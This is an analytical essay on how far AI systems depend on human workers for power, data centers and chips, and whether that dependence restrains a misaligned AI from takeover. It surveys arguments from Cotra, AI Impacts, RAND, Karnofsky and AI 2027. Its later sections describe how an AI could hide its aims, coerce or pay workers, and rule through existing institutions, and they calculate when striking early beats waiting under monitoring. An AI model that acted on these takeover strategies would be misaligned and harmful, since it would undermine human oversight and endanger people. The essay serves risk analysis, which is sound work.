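# AI's dependence on human labor for power, data centers and chips before capable robots

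## What AI systems need from human workers

AI systems depend on chips, data centers, cooling equipment and power stations, and on the factories and mines that supply them. People operate, repair and replace nearly all of this infrastructure. This dependence matters to researchers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with what people want. Their gravest concern is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will, whether or not people survive. An AI that needs electricians may have a reason not to harm them, and they may have some leverage over it. But the need for workers may not protect anyone if it is short-lived, or if the AI can easily pay or force people to work.

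### From a query to a mine

A question to one of OpenAI's models may go to the company's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in its data center directory, that the campus cost $31.2 billion and that its computing hardware can draw 824 megawatts. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings; Epoch estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene third among the sites Epoch tracks and notes that San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and reckons that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

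Accelerators, chips built for AI computation, process the query. The most common kind are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Abilene uses Nvidia B200s and B300s, with the combined computing power of roughly a million H100s, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit of computing power. The chips sit in servers, which are housed in tall cabinets called racks. Data center technicians install the servers, trace faults and remove failed ones, while hardware engineers watch for problems that software cannot fix.

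Chips give off heat and have to exchange data with each other and with the outside world, so data centers need cooling and networking. Abilene uses liquid cooling, which winter weather disrupted early in 2026, taking buildings offline for several days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Facilities engineers look after the pumps and chillers, and cable technicians look after the network. Much of this work is less high-tech than the machinery around it. In Hindustan Times' *What it’s like to work in one of America’s data centers*, James Waddy, a lead engineer at a site in Ashburn, Virginia, walks 30,000 steps a day, sniffing for burning equipment and feeling tubes for cracks. His employer wants its centers to be down for no more than about 30 seconds a year.

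The Abilene campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts of electricity, including cooling. Crusoe, the company that developed it, draws partly on the Texas grid and partly on a gas turbine plant that it built on the site because grid capacity was slow to arrive. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, puts the plant's capacity at 300 megawatts, while Cleanview, working from permit documents, puts it at 360. Turbine plant operators, technicians and maintenance workers were among the staff Crusoe expected to need, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Data centers also need electricians, and an advertisement for them by the AI company xAI covers high- and medium-voltage distribution, backup power and grounding. Off site, line crews repair the grid's wires, control-room staff keep supply matched to demand, and pipeline workers keep gas flowing to the turbines.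 A private gas plant therefore replaces some of the dependence on the grid with dependence on the gas network.

Equipment at each of these layers wears out and needs spare parts. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, reports that at Oracle's sites, logistics and inventory staff order parts and receive shipments, while facilities engineers repair the electrical, mechanical and cooling systems. Pitcock is an Oracle executive arguing that data centers employ people, so his totals should be treated with caution, but there is little reason to doubt his job titles. The parts come from factories with their own machinists, assemblers and drivers.

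The accelerators wear out too. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, though gentler use might extend that. New ones are made in fabs, or chip factories, where process engineers tune the production steps and equipment technicians repair the machines, including on the night shift. Each step in the supply chain has only a few key firms, and much of what their engineers know is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is not written down but passed from person to person through apprenticeship. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee points to thousands of workers in Taiwan who handle very specific details, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

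The bottom layer is raw materials and transport. Silicon wafers start as high-purity quartz, which miners dig out of a small number of specialized sites and which drivers, dockworkers and ships' crews then move. Lee argues that one compound of workers next to the data center would not be enough, because the work is spread across many places. If a fab needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole or squeeze through the crawl space where a fiber optic cable has failed.

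It is also hard to say where AI's supply chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy, given the many thousands of components involved. A mine, for example, needs tires and explosives, and the plants that make those have their own suppliers. Cotra answered that robots with broad skills would have to do the many obscure upstream jobs, since nobody will automate each one separately. She did not say where the supply chain ends, but she wants someone to map all of it and record which work people do and which work machines do.

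### Self-sufficient AI

Most discussion of AI milestones concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which, read literally, could include physical work such as plumbing. Here AGI means an AI able to do essentially all work that a person can do remotely. Such a system could monitor Abilene's sensors, schedule the repairs, order the parts and help design the next generation of accelerators. It would still need a robot or a person to feel a tube for cracks. AGI could therefore arrive while AI's dependence on human physical labor remained almost unchanged.

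In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on human labor. She defined it as a set of AI systems together with the physical industry they run on, including the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that maintain it all. The systems would pass her test if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra chose this test because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and a misaligned AI that killed everyone before passing it would also destroy itself.

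Whether an AI system counts as self-sufficient depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be able to operate robots well enough to run a gas turbine plant while Crusoe and every other operator still employed people to do it. If those people died, the AI systems might have no robots in place and too little time to build any before the power failed, though Cotra allows that they might find some creative way out. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition because she expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to automate their own operations quickly once they can. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee is less sure that companies will have an incentive to automate everything. He thinks it will often be cheaper to have a specialized machine do 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest, so dependence on people could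 persist because of cost.

Cotra defines self-sufficiency as a threshold, but AI would approach it gradually. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she measures a sector by how much output it would lose if people disappeared from it, which is 100% in every major sector today. Farms have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but without people the tractors would sit idle. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could keep some production going alone, however poorly. "Parity" is the point at which losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" is the point at which output would rise if people left. She applies these terms to AI production, meaning chips, fabs, toolmakers, power plants and the rest of the stack. Barely self-sufficient AI belongs near the low end of this scale. She also expects a period when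 nobody can tell whether AI has crossed the self-sufficiency threshold, because a few people would still be doing odd jobs throughout the stack and it would be unclear how replaceable they were.

The minimum human workforce is the smallest number of people whose work would keep a given population of AI systems running. AI systems are self-sufficient when that number is zero, but Cotra thinks that weaker thresholds, reached earlier, may matter more for policy. In AI-directed human labor, people do physical tasks by following an AI's step-by-step instructions, for example with a camera and an earpiece connecting them. If the AI supplies the knowledge, a veteran technician becomes easier to replace with anyone who can do the physical work. General-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks, including ones nobody built or programmed them for, would replace the people doing that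 work too.

### Staying on, replacing and growing

"AI needs people" can mean that people keep existing systems running, replace worn hardware, or add more hardware. Each task requires different workers, and their absence would affect AI systems after a different length of time.

The most immediate need of AI systems is to keep running. At Abilene, this depends on turbine operators, engineers on their rounds, grid staff and gas suppliers. The winter cooling failure gives some sense of how directly computation depends on their work, but little indication of how long a well-prepared site could run with no one present.

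Replacing hardware is slower and involves much more of the supply chain. A technician may be able to replace a failed pump with a spare, but once the spares run out, a factory has to make more. Replacing accelerators eventually requires fabs, the companies that make their tools, and a supply of quartz. An AI population that could power its existing machines but not make new chips would shrink as its chips failed, perhaps over many years.

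AI systems need the most on-site human labor when their data centers are expanding. Pitcock counts more than 8,000 construction workers at Abilene since building began in 2024. In early 2025, Crusoe spoke of more than 100 permanent jobs there, while Pitcock says that Oracle's sites typically have more than a thousand people as operations expand. Those two figures may cover different phases and employers, but the construction figure is larger than either. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* describes electricians, equipment operators and technicians coming from more than 20 states. The number of AI copies can grow for a while without any of these workers. Cotra points out that AI systems could first make their software more efficient or distill themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. When those gains ran out, they would need more hardware.

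Cotra's definition requires all of this, including growth. A misaligned AI might not need to be self-sufficient on the day it lost its human workers, as long as it was confident that it could become so by building robots and relearning chipmaking before its hardware failed. The risk of that gamble depends on how long chips and power systems last.

### What follows from the dependence

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that AI still needs people, that it therefore will not harm them, and that people can therefore win concessions from it.

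Hardly anyone disputes that AI still needs people. Even Cotra, who expects AI to become self-sufficient far sooner than Lee does, says that current systems clearly lack the abilities self-sufficiency would require.

AI's dependence on human workers is not enough to show that it won't harm people. AI Impacts reasons that an AI which killed everyone would lose the workers who run the grid, make spare parts and produce GPUs, so killing humanity would amount to suicide. As AI Impacts acknowledges, this assumes the AI has long-term goals, since otherwise it would have little reason to care about its own survival. Even then, the argument only gives the AI a reason not to kill everyone before it can replace their work. It could still kill some people, coerce the useful ones, or wait until it no longer needed them. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly moves from dependence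 to safety when it argues that AI and humans live in symbiosis. One reply grants that this is probably true today but says it will stop being true once AI systems can maintain their own mines, factories and power supply. Another observes that humans depend on animals, and that most large land animals have ended up as livestock. The comparison is crude, but it shows that an AI could need people without treating them well.

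For people to extract terms from an AI, further conditions would have to hold. Workers would have to be able to withhold their labor, and enough of them would have to do so together. The AI's outside option, meaning what it gets if no agreement is reached, would also have to be poor. An AI that could hire other workers, threaten these ones or bring in robots would have a good outside option. Skilled trades do have some leverage at present. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* that data center projects are pushing up wages in these trades. But these workers are bargaining with companies over pay, which is different from getting an AI to give up power. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

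One camp holds that the need for human labor restrains a misaligned AI for as long as it lasts. The other holds that such an AI could take control first and deal with its labor problem afterwards. They part over these questions:

- How long would data centers and power supplies run if nobody tended them? If the answer is days, losing the workforce is fatal to the AI. If it is years, there may be time to build a substitute.
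- How much of chipmaking rests on tacit knowledge, and could a capable AI recover it from manuals, sensors and trial and error?
- How large is the minimum human workforce? Tens of millions of people spread over the world are hard to coerce or recruit in secret. A thousand might not be.
- Can people turn dependence into bargaining power, given that they would have to coordinate and that an AI could offer some of them a good deal?
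- Can robots do the physical work, at a cost and reliability that would let them replace people rather than assist them?
- How soon could there be enough of them? Forecasts for the end of the dependence run from under ten years to never.

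## The view that dependence on people restrains AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could end humanity, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). It argues that the AI would lose too, because it would have killed the workers who kept it running.

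### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The argument has five steps:

1. The AI has long-term goals, so it cares about what happens years from now.
2. It has to survive in order to keep pursuing those goals.
3. Its survival depends on work that people do.
4. It has never done all of this work itself, so it can't be confident that it would succeed.
5. Killing everyone would therefore stake its goals on untested skills, and an AI that cared about those goals would not accept the risk.

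The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If keeping the hardware running takes 100 independent tasks, and the AI has a 99% chance of getting each one right without practice, its chance of getting all of them right is only about 37%. The real supply chain involves far more than 100 tasks. But this calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because an AI that failed at a task could usually try again. It would only have to succeed before its existing machines stopped working, and one LessWrong reader suggested that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn.

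AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might be able to work out the whole supply chain alone, but argues that the AI could not know this without trying. Good robots would help less than one might expect, because most people have fully capable hands and still find particular trades hard to learn.

AI Impacts thinks people would notice if a misaligned AI practiced running its supply chain before trying to do without them. The AI may be able to hide its goals, but it would struggle to hide making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. People might even request such a test, for example by asking an AI to design von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves, though AI Impacts calls this an obviously dangerous request. The real request is likely to be more mundane. If Cotra is right that fabs and toolmakers will automate quickly once they can, AI systems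 will practice running the supply chain openly, as paid work, and few people will treat it as a warning sign.

An AI could also coerce or persuade skilled workers until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they live all over the world and may have little in common politically. This seems to me AI Impacts' weakest answer.

People who disagree about nearly everything already keep supply chains running because employers pay them to. Someone who services pumps at a power station does not have to approve of whoever controls the company, or even know who does. Workers would be less willing to cooperate if they had learned that an AI was killing people elsewhere.

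Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. The argument does not cover an AI without long-term goals, but AI Impacts adds that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone. The fear of takeover often rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal. This incentive is weaker without long-term goals. AI Impacts regards murder-suicide, which also occurs among humans, as a real but smaller problem.

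Dependence restrains an AI only if the AI understands that it is dependent, so an AI could still destroy the people it needs by mistake. Another reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. In this scenario, a fairly weak AI plays the part of a villain without thinking ahead and seizes enough computing power, communications and electricity to do enormous damage. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to provide it.

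The sharpest criticism came from a reader on the AI Impacts blog, who agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days but complained that the essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side. The reader thought such an AI would look for partial fixes to its supply problem, and that the essay had missed obvious ones. LessWrong readers suggested that the AI might find a much simpler way to make computing hardware, that people might simplify chipmaking themselves before any conflict began, or that the AI might force a fraction of today's workforce to keep working. Nobody showed that any of these would work, but the fourth step assumes that the AI would find no adequate fix, and the essay does little to rule one out.

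Yudkowsky's defenders also reply that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent. That may be true of the AI he had in mind, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because an AI could become able to cause a catastrophe well before it could run a mine.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

AI Impacts considers what an AI would choose to do, but dependence might also limit what it could do, regardless of its goals. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon reached a version of this conclusion in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organization RAND.

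Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) explains that his team doubted such numbers were useful to policymakers. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate climate change, asking in each case whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would try.

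The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too dispersed. It could not rule out extinction through pathogens. It concluded that deliberate warming was a true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling the warming scenario a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis.

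Across all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection.

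Vermeer says an AI that lacked any of these would fail. The condition about maintainers matters because it is hard to kill everyone. Some communities would isolate themselves and survive the first disaster, so the AI would have to keep acting against them after society had begun to collapse. By then, many of the people who kept it running would be dead. In the pathogen scenario, according to the report, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down" before the AI could kill everyone.

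This also covers an AI with no interest in its own survival, a case that AI Impacts has to leave out. Such an AI would not be deterred by the prospect of losing its workers, but it would still stop functioning when the power failed. However, the protection applies only to extinction, not to the deaths of billions, and even against extinction it is incomplete. The report warns that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity could die out without the AI having to kill the survivors. The condition will also become easier to meet as robots spread. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI systems a physical presence, though moving around is much easier than maintaining a power grid.

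The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It sees no reason why a more capable AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. Its main objection is that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. The example understates what conquest takes, because a German army was already in the country and an AI would start without one. But the Observatory is right that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does. An AI that had control could then take as long as it liked to do anything else.

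One reader objected that this changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defense of the study, but it doesn't support the hope that dependence will prevent takeover, since an AI that took control could keep its maintainers at work.

### Why Lee doubts that an AI could take control

Timothy B. Lee argued in an earlier essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, that an AI would struggle to take over the world. He was criticizing "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which an AI quickly becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, and takes control. He wrote that intelligence would help, but controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of these. Few if any robots at the time could fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

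Readers pointed Lee to Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, in which Holden Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs without bodies could still threaten civilization. In response, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. He argued that almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. A deserted island would need ports and airports before construction could start, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could accumulate small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

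The example is convincing for an AI that has to build its forces from nothing while governments are still functioning, but less so for one that misuses existing organizations. One reader pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse already pack items at a machine's direction, so an AI that had taken over the system could ship what it liked without their knowing. Another observed that people with remote jobs can already pay strangers to do things in cities they will never visit. Neither reader explained how an AI could go from there to controlling the world, but both showed that it might get a lot of physical work done without recruiting anyone to its cause.

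In his second essay on the subject, also in Understanding AI, Lee argued that much of what an AI would need to know is locked up in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organizations. In the comments, replies that appear to be Lee's add that employees would grow suspicious if a stranger kept asking them weirdly specific questions, and that an AI has no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face. A reader asked whether large organizations had really been so good at resisting phishing. A simpler objection is that an AI might not need to trick anyone into handing over internal data, because companies give AI systems access to it so that the systems can do useful work.

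His point about physical testing is stronger. A million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flew. Simulations rely on simplifying assumptions, and checking those requires comparing the results with a real test. A critic replied that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, without prototypes, because they can draw on data from earlier projects. Much of the dispute over know-how is about whether chipmaking is more like building a rocket or a skyscraper.

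Lee found it "totally plausible" that putting AI in charge of everything would lead to trouble, and he wanted people to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. One reader went further and suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another preferred requiring an on-site operator for every ten or so repair robots. The first reader answered that inspectors could spot a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden wireless connection. Either rule would have a large economic cost and would have to hold in every country able to build such robots. If dependence needs this much protection, it is better understood as a policy that people could abandon than as a fixed barrier to takeover.

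### Humans and chimpanzees

People who fear an AI takeover often compare humans to chimpanzees, worrying that a more intelligent AI would come to have the same power over us that we have over them. Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible* quotes its author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that chimpanzees and other species survive only because we "deign to allow it".

But humans never relied on chimpanzees to survive. Chimpanzees did not grow their food or heat their houses, so people could destroy chimpanzees' forests without losing workers they needed. An AI that still needs human workers has a reason to spare people that humans never had to spare chimpanzees. Once AI is self-sufficient, the comparison is much closer.

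Even before then, an AI could need some people without needing everyone. One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expected that an AI's most efficient route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping "a number of humans" around, perhaps for generations. They would have to include electricians, fab technicians, and the people who feed, house and train them, but might still be a small share of the eight billion people alive.

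To restrain an AI, dependence on people must also outweigh any reasons it has to get rid of them. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons. Living things contain energy that an AI could use, and people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. An AI could put off using the energy until it had robots, since the energy would still be there. A rival would be more urgent, but the AI could prevent one by taking control of the data centers and fabs and leaving the staff in their jobs.

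## The view that AI could take control while still needing human labor

The argument that AI could take over before it has robots starts from the observation that rulers have always depended on the people they rule, but this has rarely given those people control of the state. Medieval kings needed farmers to grow their food, and modern dictators need engineers to run power stations. On this view, an AI would need enough people to keep working to maintain its hardware, but it would not need their consent to its rule.

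### A large population of AIs without bodies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. By "defeat" he meant that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Only killing everyone would leave the AIs with no human workers. He set aside why AIs might want to do this and asked only whether they would succeed.

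Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Drawing on an earlier report by Cotra, he supposed that the first AI able to do any remote job would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the AI could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and make their software more efficient, which might increase their number to billions.

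Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to an equally large population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those humans, and so about the AIs too. The AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading. People would also do much of the work for them, because companies would profit from using AIs throughout the economy. In the meantime, the AIs could mostly behave themselves, just as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks on the government and wait until they have a real chance of winning.

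Karnofsky accepts that the AIs' position would be harder because people could switch off servers, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find a way to protect part of its hardware. Once it had enough allies and destructive power, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He is also not much reassured by the idea that rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs. If the AIs sided with each other, the outcome would depend on their combined strength against that of people.

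The essay says much less about who would keep all this hardware running. A protected server site still needs electricity and spare parts, and the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario seem to get them from a human economy that keeps running around them. He therefore does little to show that AI could manage without human workers. He assumes that AIs could keep using human labor while they became strong enough to overpower people.

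A later critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found a takeover plausible but doubted it would happen the way Karnofsky described. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output, so the critic expected governments to pay for the project and steer it toward military uses. The critic also argued that a manager who suddenly received a million knowledge workers would struggle to find useful work for them, and that an invention usually makes money only after people have built prototypes, run trials, satisfied regulators and found customers. If so, the AIs would depend on human labor for their income as well as their electricity.

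But the critic also thought that rivalry between governments could help the AIs. A government worried about spies and missiles might build its AI a secure site with its own power supply and isolated, nationalistic staff. The AI would then have a protected base without persuading anyone to provide one.

### Control first, robots afterwards

Cotra thinks AI could hold power before it was self-sufficient, and that it might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure it lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. In Planned Obsolescence she writes that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, which would make takeover "trivial". Takeover might be possible earlier, but it would be harder.

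The most detailed account of AI taking control while it still needs human labor is AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025. In one of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned AI, Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. In this ending, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point Agent-5 has not won a war, and the great expansion of robot production is still to come.

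AI 2027 has people carry out that expansion in 2028. The United States and China, each warned by its own AI that the other is arming, set up special economic zones for new factories. Very high pay attracts people who have lost their jobs to AI, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their construction work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 a few niche industries still supply the robot economy with useful goods. The AI kills people in mid-2030, two and a half years after they lost their last plausible chance of control. The summary of AI 2027 also says that the AI releases the bioweapon only once there are enough robots.

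Cotra cites AI 2027 as an example of an AI that gets people to provide its infrastructure, perhaps in secret. But in the scenario, the factories are public and Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in them. Only the AI's intentions are secret. AI Impacts hopes that people would notice an AI practicing how to run its own supply chain, but in AI 2027 people notice and respond by investing.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes a similar sequence. It argues that once an AI secretly controlled the leading AI companies, killing people would be easier than automating the economy. But the AI would automate the economy first, because it would need human workers until it had done so. One reader replied that people would be quite happy to help with the automation. The reader added that the AI would only have to automate what it needed, such as computers, transport and mining,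 and could ignore food and medicine.

AI 2027 is a story, so it can show that this order of events is coherent but not that it is likely. It compares predicting what such an AI would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also assumes that Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any person by mid-2028, that officials keep trusting it despite earlier warnings, and that China's AI makes a deal with it instead of exposing it. If one of these assumptions failed, the AI might have to keep people working for it after they had found out what it wanted.

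### Why people might keep working

The simplest reason people might work for an AI that had taken control is pay. Wages are useful only if they can buy food, housing and medicine, so an AI that relied on pay would have to keep much of the human economy going, including the parts it had no use for. This would significantly limit how destructive it could be, but would do little to limit its political control.

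People might also be wrong about who was in charge. If an AI gave its instructions through a company or a government, workers would take orders from managers and officials they already knew, who might believe they were making the decisions themselves. By 2029 in AI 2027, leaders and managers still hold their positions but are in charge only in name.

Coercion would be more difficult, especially with skilled work. A guard can see whether a prisoner has dug a ditch, but can't as easily tell whether a technician has serviced a pump properly. An AI with enough sensors might catch more sabotage than a human overseer would, but until it had robots or automated weapons, it would still need humans to carry out its threats.

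Finally, people might see no conflict between their interests and the AI's. In AI 2027, most diseases have cures, people who no longer work receive a generous income, and trust in the AI grows each week that it doesn't betray anyone. Workers would need a strong reason to leave well-paid jobs, and the few people offering one have already predicted several disasters that didn't happen.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. But he thinks, or at least hopes, that people wouldn't put up with it. His doubt is reasonable if people see the AI as a conqueror, but less convincing if they are paid well and their orders appear to come from an ordinary employer.

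### Conquerors who relied on local people

Small groups have sometimes taken control of societies they could not have run by themselves. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examines three such conquests and what they suggest about AI. He later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, so it is not independent support for his view.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. After an uprising drove the Spaniards out, Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army or less. Many of the local warriors resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with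 these allies and took control of the whole region.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor and gave orders through him. The Spaniards later killed the emperor and ruled through puppets, chiefly Manco Inca. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand soldiers of his own. With the help of local allies, he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, even though his enemies sometimes had more cannons.

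Kokotajlo concludes that an AI could take over through conflict among humans rather than a war between humans and robots. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, relying on obedient humans to suppress the rest. The AI would need to be better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy, but perhaps not by much.

He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success, he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He later withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence for withdrawing it is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a history textbook, gives some independent support on the role of local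 people. It reports that Pizarro's men exploited internal conflicts to form alliances on their way to the Inca capital, and it lists divisions within the empires, along with Spanish boldness, guns and horses, among the reasons historians give for the conquests.

The aftermath of the fighting is even more relevant to AI, because the Spaniards needed the people they had conquered. They forced many of them to work, most notoriously in the silver mines at Potosí. This need gave the Spaniards a reason to keep a workforce alive, but it was also why they enslaved it.

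The precedent has limits. Manco Inca escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. The conquerors could fight in person and eat what local farmers grew, while an AI without robots would rely on others for every physical act. Its opponents might also be able to switch it off, and it would need spare parts from an industry that a war could easily disrupt.

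### Acting early or waiting for robots

An AI that still needed people would have to decide when to move against them. According to one LessWrong commenter, an AI that acted early might fail to rebuild its supply chain in time, but if it waited, people might shut it down or launch a rival misaligned AI.

Suppose an AI faces a 10% chance each year that people will shut it down or replace it, and expects to wait five years for robots that can do all the work it needs. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it then has a 95% chance of taking control, its chance of success by waiting is 0.59 × 0.95, or about 56%. Acting early improves its chances only if an early attempt is more than 56% likely to succeed.

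These inputs are only illustrations, and the result is sensitive to them. The table shows the AI's overall chance of success if it waits, assuming a 95% chance of success at the end:

| Yearly risk of shutdown or replacement | Wait of 2 years | Wait of 5 years | Wait of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 33% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% | 3% |

An AI that faced little risk while waiting could wait a decade for robots and lose relatively little. At a yearly risk of 30%, even an attempt to take control with poor odds would look better than waiting five years. Closer monitoring could therefore push a misaligned AI to act sooner by making it riskier to wait. Monitoring is still worthwhile if it also makes an early attempt less likely to succeed, as it probably would.

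The calculation changes if acting early means taking control and keeping the workers. Suppose this would cut the AI's yearly risk from 10% to 1% while it waits five years for its robots. If the attempt to take control has a chance *c* of succeeding, the AI's overall chance is *c* × 0.99⁵ × 0.95, or about 0.90*c*. This is better than waiting quietly if *c* is above 62%.

Suppose instead that the AI kills everyone at the start and has a 50% chance of rebuilding its supply chain before its hardware fails. Even if the attack is certain to work, the AI's overall chance of success is only 50%, less than the 56% it gets from waiting. With these numbers, the need for human labor makes early extinction worse for the AI than waiting, however strong it is, but a strong enough AI would still do better by taking control early than by waiting. If its chance of rebuilding in time were 90%, killing everyone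 would be nearly as good for the AI as ruling them.

This arithmetic treats success as all or nothing. An AI that could get much of what it wanted without a takeover would have more to lose by attempting one, and people might be able to offer it acceptable terms. It might also have little idea of its chances, since nobody has done this before. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that many classic accounts of AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, deciding whether to try involves much more complex trade-offs.

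The AIs in AI 2027 behave much as we would expect from the calculation. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps building up its influence. Consensus-1, the AI that replaces it, has no rival and grows stronger over time, so it can wait until it hardly needs people.

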